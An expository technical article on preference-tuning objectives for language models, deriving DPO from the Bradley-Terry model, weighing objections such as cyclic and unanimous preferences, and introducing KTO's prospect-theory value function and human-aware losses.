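# Prospect-theoretic and noise-contrastive alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model in language-model alignment

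## How do language models learn from comparisons between answers?

Given a prompt x, a language model writes an answer y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each token, and the probability of the whole answer, π(y|x), is the product of these probabilities. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches the model to continue text plausibly, including text that nobody would want from an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people share. A good assistant should know of it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers use judgements of answers by people or other models to change which answers the model tends to give.

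Most preference tuning uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two hidden scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. One newer family of methods, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), instead uses a value function from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Another, which includes Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) and the related InfoNCA, uses a classification method from statistics. Both families keep much of the mathematics of the standard approach, but they have to handle a term that cancels out when the standard approach compares answers in pairs.

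### Demonstrations and judgements

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, as it did in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT with about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts. Later stages measure change against a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, π_ref. The model in training is π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters.

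Demonstrations take a lot of work to write, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Human feedback takes several forms. Paired feedback records which of two answers to the same prompt is better, usually writing the preferred answer as y_w and the rejected one as y_l. Unpaired feedback labels a single answer as good or bad. A score places an answer on a scale. Ouyang and colleagues collected all of these. Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. They also rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked yes/no boxes for faults such as invented facts. Ouyang and colleagues used only the rankings for training and the ratings and boxes for evaluation.

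Some forms of feedback are easier to collect than others. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argue that good/bad labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preferences. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, point out that scoring K answers takes K judgements, while comparing every pair takes K(K−1)/2. One form can be converted into another, but this can add assumptions or discard information. Splitting a pair into one "good" and one "bad" answer assumes that the winner was good and the loser bad, when both may have been poor. Reducing a set of scored answers to the best one and a random other discards the remaining answers and all the scores.

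Judgements are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A training method therefore needs a rule that relates the quality of two answers to the probability that a labeller will prefer one over the other.

### The Bradley-Terry model

R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry supplied such a rule for paired comparisons in general. Suppose that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), which nobody observes. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

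P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at t = 0. Take scores of 2 and 1. Since exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, the first answer wins with probability 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Put another way, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins.

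Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each annotator perceives that score plus a personal bias and picks whichever answer looks higher. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between the biases for the two answers has a logistic distribution. A normal distribution gives the closely related Thurstone model of 1927 instead. Critics dispute several of these assumptions, including that a single consistent ranking exists, but the derivation that follows assumes they hold.

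The Bradley-Terry model was first used to rank competitors such as sports teams, each of which plays many matches. Language-model leaderboards are similar. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In preference-tuning data, however, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for it. The solution is to learn a function that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, so that evidence about one answer also helps to score similar ones.

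### Fitting a reward model

That function is the reward model, r_φ, usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a distribution over tokens. Training adjusts its parameters φ to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

over the pairs in the dataset. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss on that pair is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. With the scores the other way round it is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger.

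Pairs from the same ranking share answers, so they are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs as if they were, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which labellers agree with one another.

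The loss determines the scores only up to a shift, which can differ between prompts. Adding the same amount f(x) to the scores of all answers to a prompt x leaves their differences, and so the predicted preferences, unchanged. A reward model fitted to pairs can therefore rank the answers to one prompt, but an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer scoring 1 on another.

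### Reward with a penalty for drift

Once a reward model exists, the obvious next step is to train the language model to produce answers with high reward. Unrestrained, this goes wrong: the model drifts into regions where the reward model has seen no data and its scores are unreliable, and it may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty. For each prompt, training seeks the π_θ that maximises

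E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over answers that π_θ itself generates. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is the average, over answers from π_θ, of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This quantity, the log-ratio, says how much more or less likely training has made an answer: zero means no change, positive means more likely, negative means less. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant β > 0 sets the price of drift.

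In practice developers optimise this objective with reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). On paper, however, it has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in a few lines. Since both terms are averages over answers from π, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

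The reward can move inside the logarithm, which turns the expression into log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β))]. The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution over answers, but its values do not sum to 1. Their sum is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

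For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, β = 1, and the rewards are again 2 and 1, but the reference model favours the worse answer.

| Answer | Reward r | π_ref | π_ref·exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 2.17 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

Here Z(x) = 1.48 + 2.17 = 3.65. The optimal policy doubles the probability of A, but B remains more likely because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. With β = 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.65, and with β = 0.1 it exceeds 0.999.

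### From the solution to Direct Preference Optimization

For a real model Z(x) is out of reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of a hundred tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids computing it by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

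r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The reward of an answer is therefore β times its log-ratio under the optimal model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the table, the prompt term is log 3.65 ≈ 1.30, and adding it recovers the rewards of both answers, 0.70 + 1.30 = 2 for answer A and −0.30 + 1.30 = 1 for answer B.

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). Substituting the expression above for each reward gives

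[β·log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β·log Z(x)] − [β·log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + β·log Z(x)].

The term β·log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it vanishes. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute for the two answers at hand. Putting the model in training in place of π* yields the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)), with r_θ(x, y) = β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

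This is the reward-model loss with r_θ in place of r_φ. The term r_θ is called the implicit reward, and it scores an answer by how much more or less likely the trained model has made it. Training therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Replacing π* with π_θ is valid because every model is optimal for its own implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the replacement loses no generality. As long as π_ref gives every answer some probability, any reward function has exactly one counterpart that differs from it only by a prompt-dependent shift and has the form of an implicit reward. That counterpart predicts the same preferences and leads to the same optimal model.

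The β·log Z(x) term cancels under two conditions. Both answers must be to the same prompt, since answers to different prompts x and x′ leave a remainder of β·log Z(x) − β·log Z(x′). The feedback model must also depend only on the difference between the rewards. The term also cancels for rankings of several answers to one prompt, because in the usual model for rankings, Plackett-Luce, it becomes a common factor that divides out. It does not cancel for a rating of a single answer, because there is no second term to subtract.

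A drawback of the cancellation, stated in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), is that multiplying the probabilities of both answers by the same number does not change the DPO loss. Implicit rewards of 0.70 and −0.30 give the same loss as −4.30 and −5.30, although in the second case the preferred answer has become far less likely than it was before training. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, but a training pair covers only two of them and does not specify where the rest of the probability goes.

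DPO keeps the constant β from the penalty and uses it to set how far apart the log-ratios must be to predict a given preference. To predict a preference of 0.73, the implicit rewards must differ by 1. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, that requires a gap of 10 between the log-ratios, so training must raise the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. At β = 0.5, their setting for summarisation, a factor of 7.4 is enough. Spread over a hundred tokens, the factor of 22,000 amounts to only about 10% per token. A small β still permits more drift, as it did in the original objective.

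Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer y_w and lowers that of the rejected answer y_l, with a weight of σ(r_θ(x, y_l) − r_θ(x, y_w)). Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight ½. Once the preferred answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected answer's, the weight falls to about 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

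In the DPO paper's own tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. These margins are modest, but DPO's procedure is much simpler than PPO's.

Notation varies between papers. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave β out of r_θ and put it in the value function, while Chen and colleagues write μ for π_ref and α for the weight of the drift penalty. The formulas here and below use the definitions just given.

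### Offline and online training

DPO in its original form is an offline method, meaning that the answers and verdicts are fixed before training starts. In online training, which PPO uses, the current model writes new answers as it learns, a reward model or another judge assesses them, and the update uses those assessments. The same loss can be used either way; iterative versions of DPO apply the original formula to new pairs collected from the current model. Offline training takes less computation, but the model learns from answers that an earlier model wrote, which may be quite different from its own. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) links the weaker results of offline methods to this mismatch. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, agrees that iterative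 DPO generally does better, but uses controlled experiments to trace much of the advantage to the explicit preference model that iterative training adds. Online training is also limited because a model can learn only from the answers it produces, so it misses good answers that it almost never writes. The experiments that introduced KTO and NCA, like those for DPO, used fixed datasets.

### What an alternative has to supply

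Because of Z(x), DPO can use a good/bad label or a score only after someone has turned it into a pair. Suppose an annotator marks answer A in the table as good. Its true reward is 2 but its implicit reward is 0.70, and the difference is log Z(x). If the true rewards of both answers were 10 points lower, both answers would be very bad, but the optimal model and the implicit rewards would be the same. The implicit reward measures an answer only relative to the others that the reference model might have given to that prompt, whereas a label or a score may describe the answer's quality in absolute terms.

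An objective that does not use paired comparisons therefore needs either a rule for learning from a single answer, including a level above which an implicit reward counts as good, or another way to handle Z(x). KTO uses a single-answer rule with a reference point borrowed from prospect theory. InfoNCA estimates Z(x) from several scored answers to the prompt, while NCA makes it part of the reward that the model must learn.

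## What are the objections to the Bradley-Terry model, and how strong are they?

DPO assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and fits that model using a loss that trains the language model directly. Some objections concern the assumption and would apply to any method that uses the Bradley-Terry model. Others concern the loss, and developers can address them without giving up Bradley-Terry.

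### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose people prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces these figures. A 70% preference corresponds to a score difference of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so A must score 0.85 above B, and B must score 0.85 above C. A then scores 1.69 above C, and the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but A wins only 30% of the time. Fitting the model to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives every answer the same score, so it predicts a 50% preference for every pair.

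Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a vector v that has an even number of entries. Their general preference model sets the log-odds that answer i beats answer j to

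s(i ≻ j) = ⟨R·v_i, v_j⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add the results) and R rotates each successive pair of entries by 90 degrees. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of s, so the two win probabilities always sum to 1. With two entries and vectors of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from v_i to v_j. Placing A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees gives each answer log-odds of 0.87 over the next, or a preference of 70%, which is the cycle above. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula reduces to r_i − r_j, the Bradley-Terry model. Given enough entries, the vectors can reproduce any pattern of pairwise log-odds. The language model processes each answer only once, so the cost grows with the number of answers K, whereas a model that reads two answers together needs on the order of K² passes to compare them all.

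To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The general preference model predicted 100% of the preferences, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so a model with one score per answer cannot exceed 67% if the three are equally common. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but because the datasets were built to contain cycles, it doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary feedback.

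On ordinary data the advantage is smaller and less certain. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the best version of the general model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a base model of 2 billion parameters, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of preference model to train a language model, and measured how often its answers beat those of GPT-4-turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Training with the general model led to a higher win rate in all twelve settings, but also to longer answers in all twelve. After the benchmark's correction for length, the Bradley-Terry model was ahead in ten.

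The Bradley-Terry model therefore provably cannot represent cyclic preferences, but how much this matters in practice is unknown. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical treatment of preference tuning, acknowledges the limit but keeps the model as the conventional choice. Even a model that can represent cycles does not settle how a language model should respond when preferences form one, since no answer in the cycle is best.

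### Unanimous verdicts

The Bradley-Terry model can represent any strength of preference between two answers short of certainty. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examine what happens when everybody prefers y to y′. A win probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in score. In the optimal policy derived earlier, the two answers have the ratio

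π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]·exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β),

which is then infinite for every value of β. The optimal policy never gives the answer y′, however likely the reference model made it and however high the price of drift.

Labels are often unanimous, even though truly unanimous preferences may be rare, because few annotators judge each pair. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With one verdict per pair, the recorded frequency is always 0 or 1. The DPO loss for a pair with unanimous labels keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, and it never reaches a minimum.

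A separate reward model has the same infinite targets, but in practice developers regularise it and it underfits, so its scores stay finite and the drift penalty in the next stage still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore attribute the overfitting to the combination of an objective that rewards extreme preferences without limit and the absence of a separately fitted reward.

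They make the first of these explicit with a general objective. Let π_data be the model that wrote the answers in the dataset, and let Ψ be any function that never decreases. Training maximises

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π_θ and y′ from π_data. If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) is r(y) − r(y′). Its average over y′ is r(y) minus a constant, which returns the standard objective. The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to them, while raising one from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41.

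Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q, so training maximises the probability of winning against an answer from π_data. Its optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_data)/β), and because a probability cannot exceed 1, β still limits how far the policy can move from π_ref. Suppose that y always beats y′ and that π_ref and π_data each give both answers a probability of ½. If a tie between identical answers counts as half a win, y wins 75% of the time on average and y′ 25%. At β = 1 the optimal odds are exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, so y receives a probability of 0.62, whereas the standard objective would give it a probability of 1.

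The corresponding loss needs no estimate of the average win probabilities. Write h for the difference between the log-ratios of the first and the second answer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that it is enough to minimise the average of (h − I/β)², where I is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Each pair counts once in each order, which gives

(h − 1/β)² + (−h)² = 2·(h − 1/(2β))² + constant.

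The IPO loss for one pair is therefore

[log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β)]².

The implicit reward of the preferred answer should end up exactly ½ above that of the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios should then differ by 5, so training should multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 148. A larger gap raises the loss again.

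IPO's fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the rejected answer more likely. At β = 0.1, this happens whenever the reference model favoured the rejected answer by a factor of more than 148, which is only about 5% per token over a hundred tokens. IPO, like DPO, constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both answers can become less likely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and a model with one adjustable parameter. With 50 comparisons of one pair and 5 of each of the other two pairs, both DPO and IPO put the answers in the wrong order.

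IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) formulates it for any table of pairwise preferences, including one with cycles. But IPO reduces the table to one average win probability per answer. In the 70% cycle, if all three answers are equally common in the data, every average is ½ and IPO leaves the reference model unchanged, as equal Bradley-Terry scores would.

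Developers can also limit the overfitting while keeping the Bradley-Terry model, for example by stopping training early. *Beyond RLHF* instead adds an explicit drift penalty to a loss on pairs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several DPO-like models on separate parts of the data and favour answers on which the models agree. The objections to the DPO loss are strong, but most do not apply to a regularised reward model that uses the same Bradley-Terry formula.

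### Predictions near certainty

Strong preferences that are not unanimous cause a different problem. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses score differences, the odds of preferring i to j must equal the odds of preferring i to k multiplied by the odds of preferring k to j.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examine how errors propagate through this chain. In their example, i beats k with probability 0.99 in the dataset, and k beats j with probability 0.02. Two models trained on this dataset learn slightly different probabilities for the first preference, 0.9999 and 0.9801, and both learn 0.02 for the second.

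| Learned P(i ≻ k) | Odds of i over k | Odds of k over j | Implied P(i ≻ j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.0204 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 (dataset) | 99 | 0.0204 | 0.67 |
| 0.9801 | 49.3 | 0.0204 | 0.50 |

One model predicts that i will almost certainly beat j, and the other gives them about even odds. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the first model, but their formula gives 0.995.) The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a small change in probability there corresponds to a large change in score, in this case 5.3. When two strong preferences oppose each other, the result is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers.

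Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the effect occurs in any smooth model of choice based on score differences, including Thurstone's. By their formula, the predicted preference changes more than twice as fast as one of its inputs in about 7% of all combinations of the two input probabilities, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%. These percentages count all combinations equally, and how often real data fall in these regions depends on how the pairs were chosen. Comparing answers of similar quality makes such cases rarer by keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues also favor comparing similar answers, based on their proof that a Bradley-Terry reward model converges to the true score differences. The error bound in that proof contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.99.

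### The supply of pairs

Another objection is that a Bradley-Terry model needs comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A chatbot user normally sees only one answer, which they may rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO for this kind of feedback.

How strong the objection is depends on who collects the data. A company with millions of user ratings would have to discard the ratings or construct pairs from them. A project that pays annotators can generate a second answer at little cost, and its annotators can compare two answers without agreeing on how good an answer must be to count as good. The Bradley-Terry formula itself also doesn't require both answers to respond to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons between answers to different prompts and got better results than with ordinary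 pairs, especially when the answers to one prompt were of similar quality. DPO cannot use such comparisons directly, because its Z(x) terms cancel only when both answers share a prompt.

### Is the correct order enough?

The most developed defence of the Bradley-Terry model in reward modelling also makes it less special. Sun and colleagues point out that a developer who wants the best available answer does not need exact preference probabilities. It is enough that the learned score r̂ puts answers in the same order as the true score r, a property they call order consistency. For any two prompt-answer combinations with different true scores,

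(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂))·(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0.

Any strictly increasing transformation of the true score satisfies this condition. If a reward model ranks 500 answers in the right order, it selects the best one even when all of its predicted probabilities are wrong.

Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right more often than wrong and make fewer mistakes as the true difference between two answers grows. Under these conditions, they show that a model that agrees closely enough with the noisy verdicts will also recover most of the true order. Such a model can be trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or as an ordinary classifier. The classifier treats the winner and loser of each pair as separate examples and learns to predict which answers win. Its predicted log-odds of winning are then used as the reward.

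They compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs across six language models, two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, six levels of annotation noise and four amounts of data. Existing reward models replaced human annotators, so the true scores were known. Each newly trained reward model then chose the best of 500 answers per prompt. The classifiers generally chose better answers than the Bradley-Terry models at every amount of data, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and their performance fell less as the noise increased. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the disagreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers suggests that human labels are usually noisier than that.

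Order consistency fully answers objections about inaccurate probabilities only when the developer uses the reward to pick from a list. Training with a drift penalty also depends on the size of the differences between rewards, because the optimal policy contains exp(r/β). Doubling every reward preserves the order but changes the optimal policy, just as halving β would. The defence also assumes that a true order exists, which a cycle of preferences rules out.

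### When the probabilities themselves matter

Some applications need the probabilities as well as the order. A language world model, for example, predicts in words what an action will lead to and how likely each outcome is. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how training on comparisons affects such a model when it starts out accurate.

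Shi and colleagues simulated a robot arm pushing a small cube past an object that it should not touch. Nine of the twelve possible outcomes involve a hazard, such as a collision or a fall. They ran each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew the exact frequency of every outcome. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on these frequencies until its hazard probabilities on new layouts were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then continued training on comparisons in which a simulated judge chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had actually happened. For this stage they used the Bradley-Terry loss, with the logarithm of the model's own probability for each outcome as its score. This equals the DPO loss with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every outcome the same probability.

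Before this training, the model placed 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. After 64 comparisons per condition, the figure was 39.0% in one run and 43.1% in another. Training on the same comparisons with a second loss, which included the judge's rule for choosing, kept the figure at 0.5% and 0.6%.

A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose a cube lands on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. When it lands on the right, "middle" is closer to the truth than "left" and wins the comparison. When it lands on the left, "left" wins. "Middle" therefore wins half of its comparisons with either side, "left" and "right" split theirs evenly, and the Bradley-Terry loss assigns one third of the probability to each outcome. More data cannot correct this, because this distribution minimizes the loss. For the robot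 task, Shi and colleagues calculated the minimum before training and predicted that 37.9% of the probability would fall on outcomes that never occur. With 1,024 comparisons per condition, the model was still close to the predicted distribution.

The practical harm was smaller than these figures suggest. With a safety threshold chosen for the original model, the retrained one wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. It also gained 3.2 points less utility per decision than a model trained with the loss that included the judge's rule, on a scale where a successful push counts as 100. Choosing a new threshold removed almost all of the difference, because the retrained model still ranked situations by risk about as well as before. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' defence, except that choosing the new threshold required the true frequencies that the comparisons were meant to replace.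 When Shi and colleagues excluded four physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of the distortion remained, but the average loss of utility fell below 1 point.

The study covers one task, one model and one judge, and it did not test other values of β or the kind of reference model that DPO normally uses. Its result is a serious warning against reading a preference-tuned model's probabilities as frequencies, but a weaker objection to tuning an assistant, where developers deliberately make good answers more likely than they were in the original text.

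### Which objections KTO and NCA address

KTO most directly addresses the shortage of preference pairs, since it learns from one labelled answer at a time. NCA and InfoNCA partly address it by using scores instead of comparisons, but they normally need several scored answers to the same prompt.

The scores also help when verdicts are unanimous. If one answer receives an 8 and another a 9, the difference gives training a finite target, which it would lack with only a verdict that the second is better. KTO has no finite target either. Its value function flattens for large gains and losses, so answers already far from the reference point influence training less, but making a desirable answer more likely always increases its value a little.

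Both families retain the logistic curve, so neither removes the instability near certainty. Neither was designed to recover how often outcomes occur, and a good/bad label describes quality without recording frequency. They were also not designed to represent cyclic preferences. KTO, NCA and InfoNCA all assign each answer a single implicit reward, so the answers can always be ranked, which rules out cycles.

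## How does prospect theory become a training objective?

KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it needs a reference point for judging each one. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the form of its training objective from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. KTO builds on the 1992 version of the theory, which Tversky and Kahneman presented in *Advances in Prospect Theory*.

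### Gains, losses and gambles

In the classical theory of choice, a person values a gamble by the final wealth each outcome would bring, weighted by its probability. In prospect theory, people instead value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and the weights they give outcomes differ from the probabilities.

The value function describes the first part. For an outcome z and a reference point z0,

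v(z) = (z − z0)^α if z ≥ z0,

v(z) = −λ·(z0 − z)^α if z < z0.

An exponent α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each additional dollar matters less the farther the outcome is from the reference point. A coefficient λ above 1 produces loss aversion, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students make many choices between gambles and sure amounts, and fitted the function to each student's choices separately. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

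A coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails earns $50 on average. With the median parameters, the gain has a value of 200^0.88 ≈ 106 and the loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −129. Their average is about −12, so the function predicts that people will refuse the bet. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), the average would be about +24 and they would accept. When asked what gain would make a possible loss of $100 acceptable, the students gave a median answer of $202, so in practice they were close to indifferent. The fitted function gives a somewhat higher figure of about $251.

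Another pair of questions in the same experiment isolates the effect of the reference point. The students first considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. If the possible loss grew by $30, the possible gain had to grow by $62 to make up for it. They then considered the same gamble with $70 added to both outcomes, so that it paid either $50 or $120. This time, if the lower payoff fell by $30, the higher one had to rise by only $29. The sums at stake were almost the same, but neither outcome was now a loss.

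The curve also bends in opposite directions above and below the reference point. By the value function alone, a sure $100 (57.5) is worth more than a 50% chance of $200 (52.9), so people avoid risk when they stand to gain. A sure loss of $100 (−129) is worse than a 50% chance of losing $200 (−119), so they take risks to avoid a loss.

The second part of the theory is a weighting function, which replaces a probability p with

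w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance as about 79%. The students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, and a 95% chance of $100 at $78. KTO leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people who read a model's answers do not see the probabilities behind them.

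### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the value function to language models by replacing money with the log-ratio. They then define a family of training losses, called human-aware losses (HALOs), that treat the log-ratio as an outcome judged against a reference point.

The definition starts from a scaled log-ratio,

s(x, y) = l(y)·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where l(y) is a positive factor. If l(y) = β, then s is the implicit reward. The reference point is the average of s over some distribution Q of answers to the same prompt. A loss is a HALO if it equals the average over the training data of

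a·v(s(x, y) − E_Q[s(x, y′)])

plus a constant, where v never decreases and a is a non-zero coefficient. Both v and a may vary from example to example. None of l, v, a and the constant may depend on the two models, although Q may.

When the model in training equals the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, so a HALO has the same value whichever model that is. The ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, −log π_θ(y|x), fails this quick test because its value depends on the model.

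DPO passes. The proof treats each preference pair as a single example, in which the preferred answer y_w is the outcome and the rejected answer y_l belongs to the context. Let Q put all of its probability on y_l, so that the implicit reward of the rejected answer becomes the reference point. With l(y) = β, v(z) = log σ(z), a = −1 and a constant of zero, the general formula becomes

−log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)),

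which is the DPO loss. Read in this way, DPO counts the preferred answer as a gain if training has raised its implicit reward above that of the rejected one, and as a loss otherwise. The value function log σ(z) resembles the psychological one only in part. Its slope is about 0.05 at a gain of 3 and 0.95 at a loss of 3, so losses do weigh more. But the slope keeps rising towards 1 as losses grow, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that sensitivity declines in that direction too. The same construction fails for IPO, whose squared loss rises again once the gap between the answers exceeds its target. No function that never decreases can produce that.

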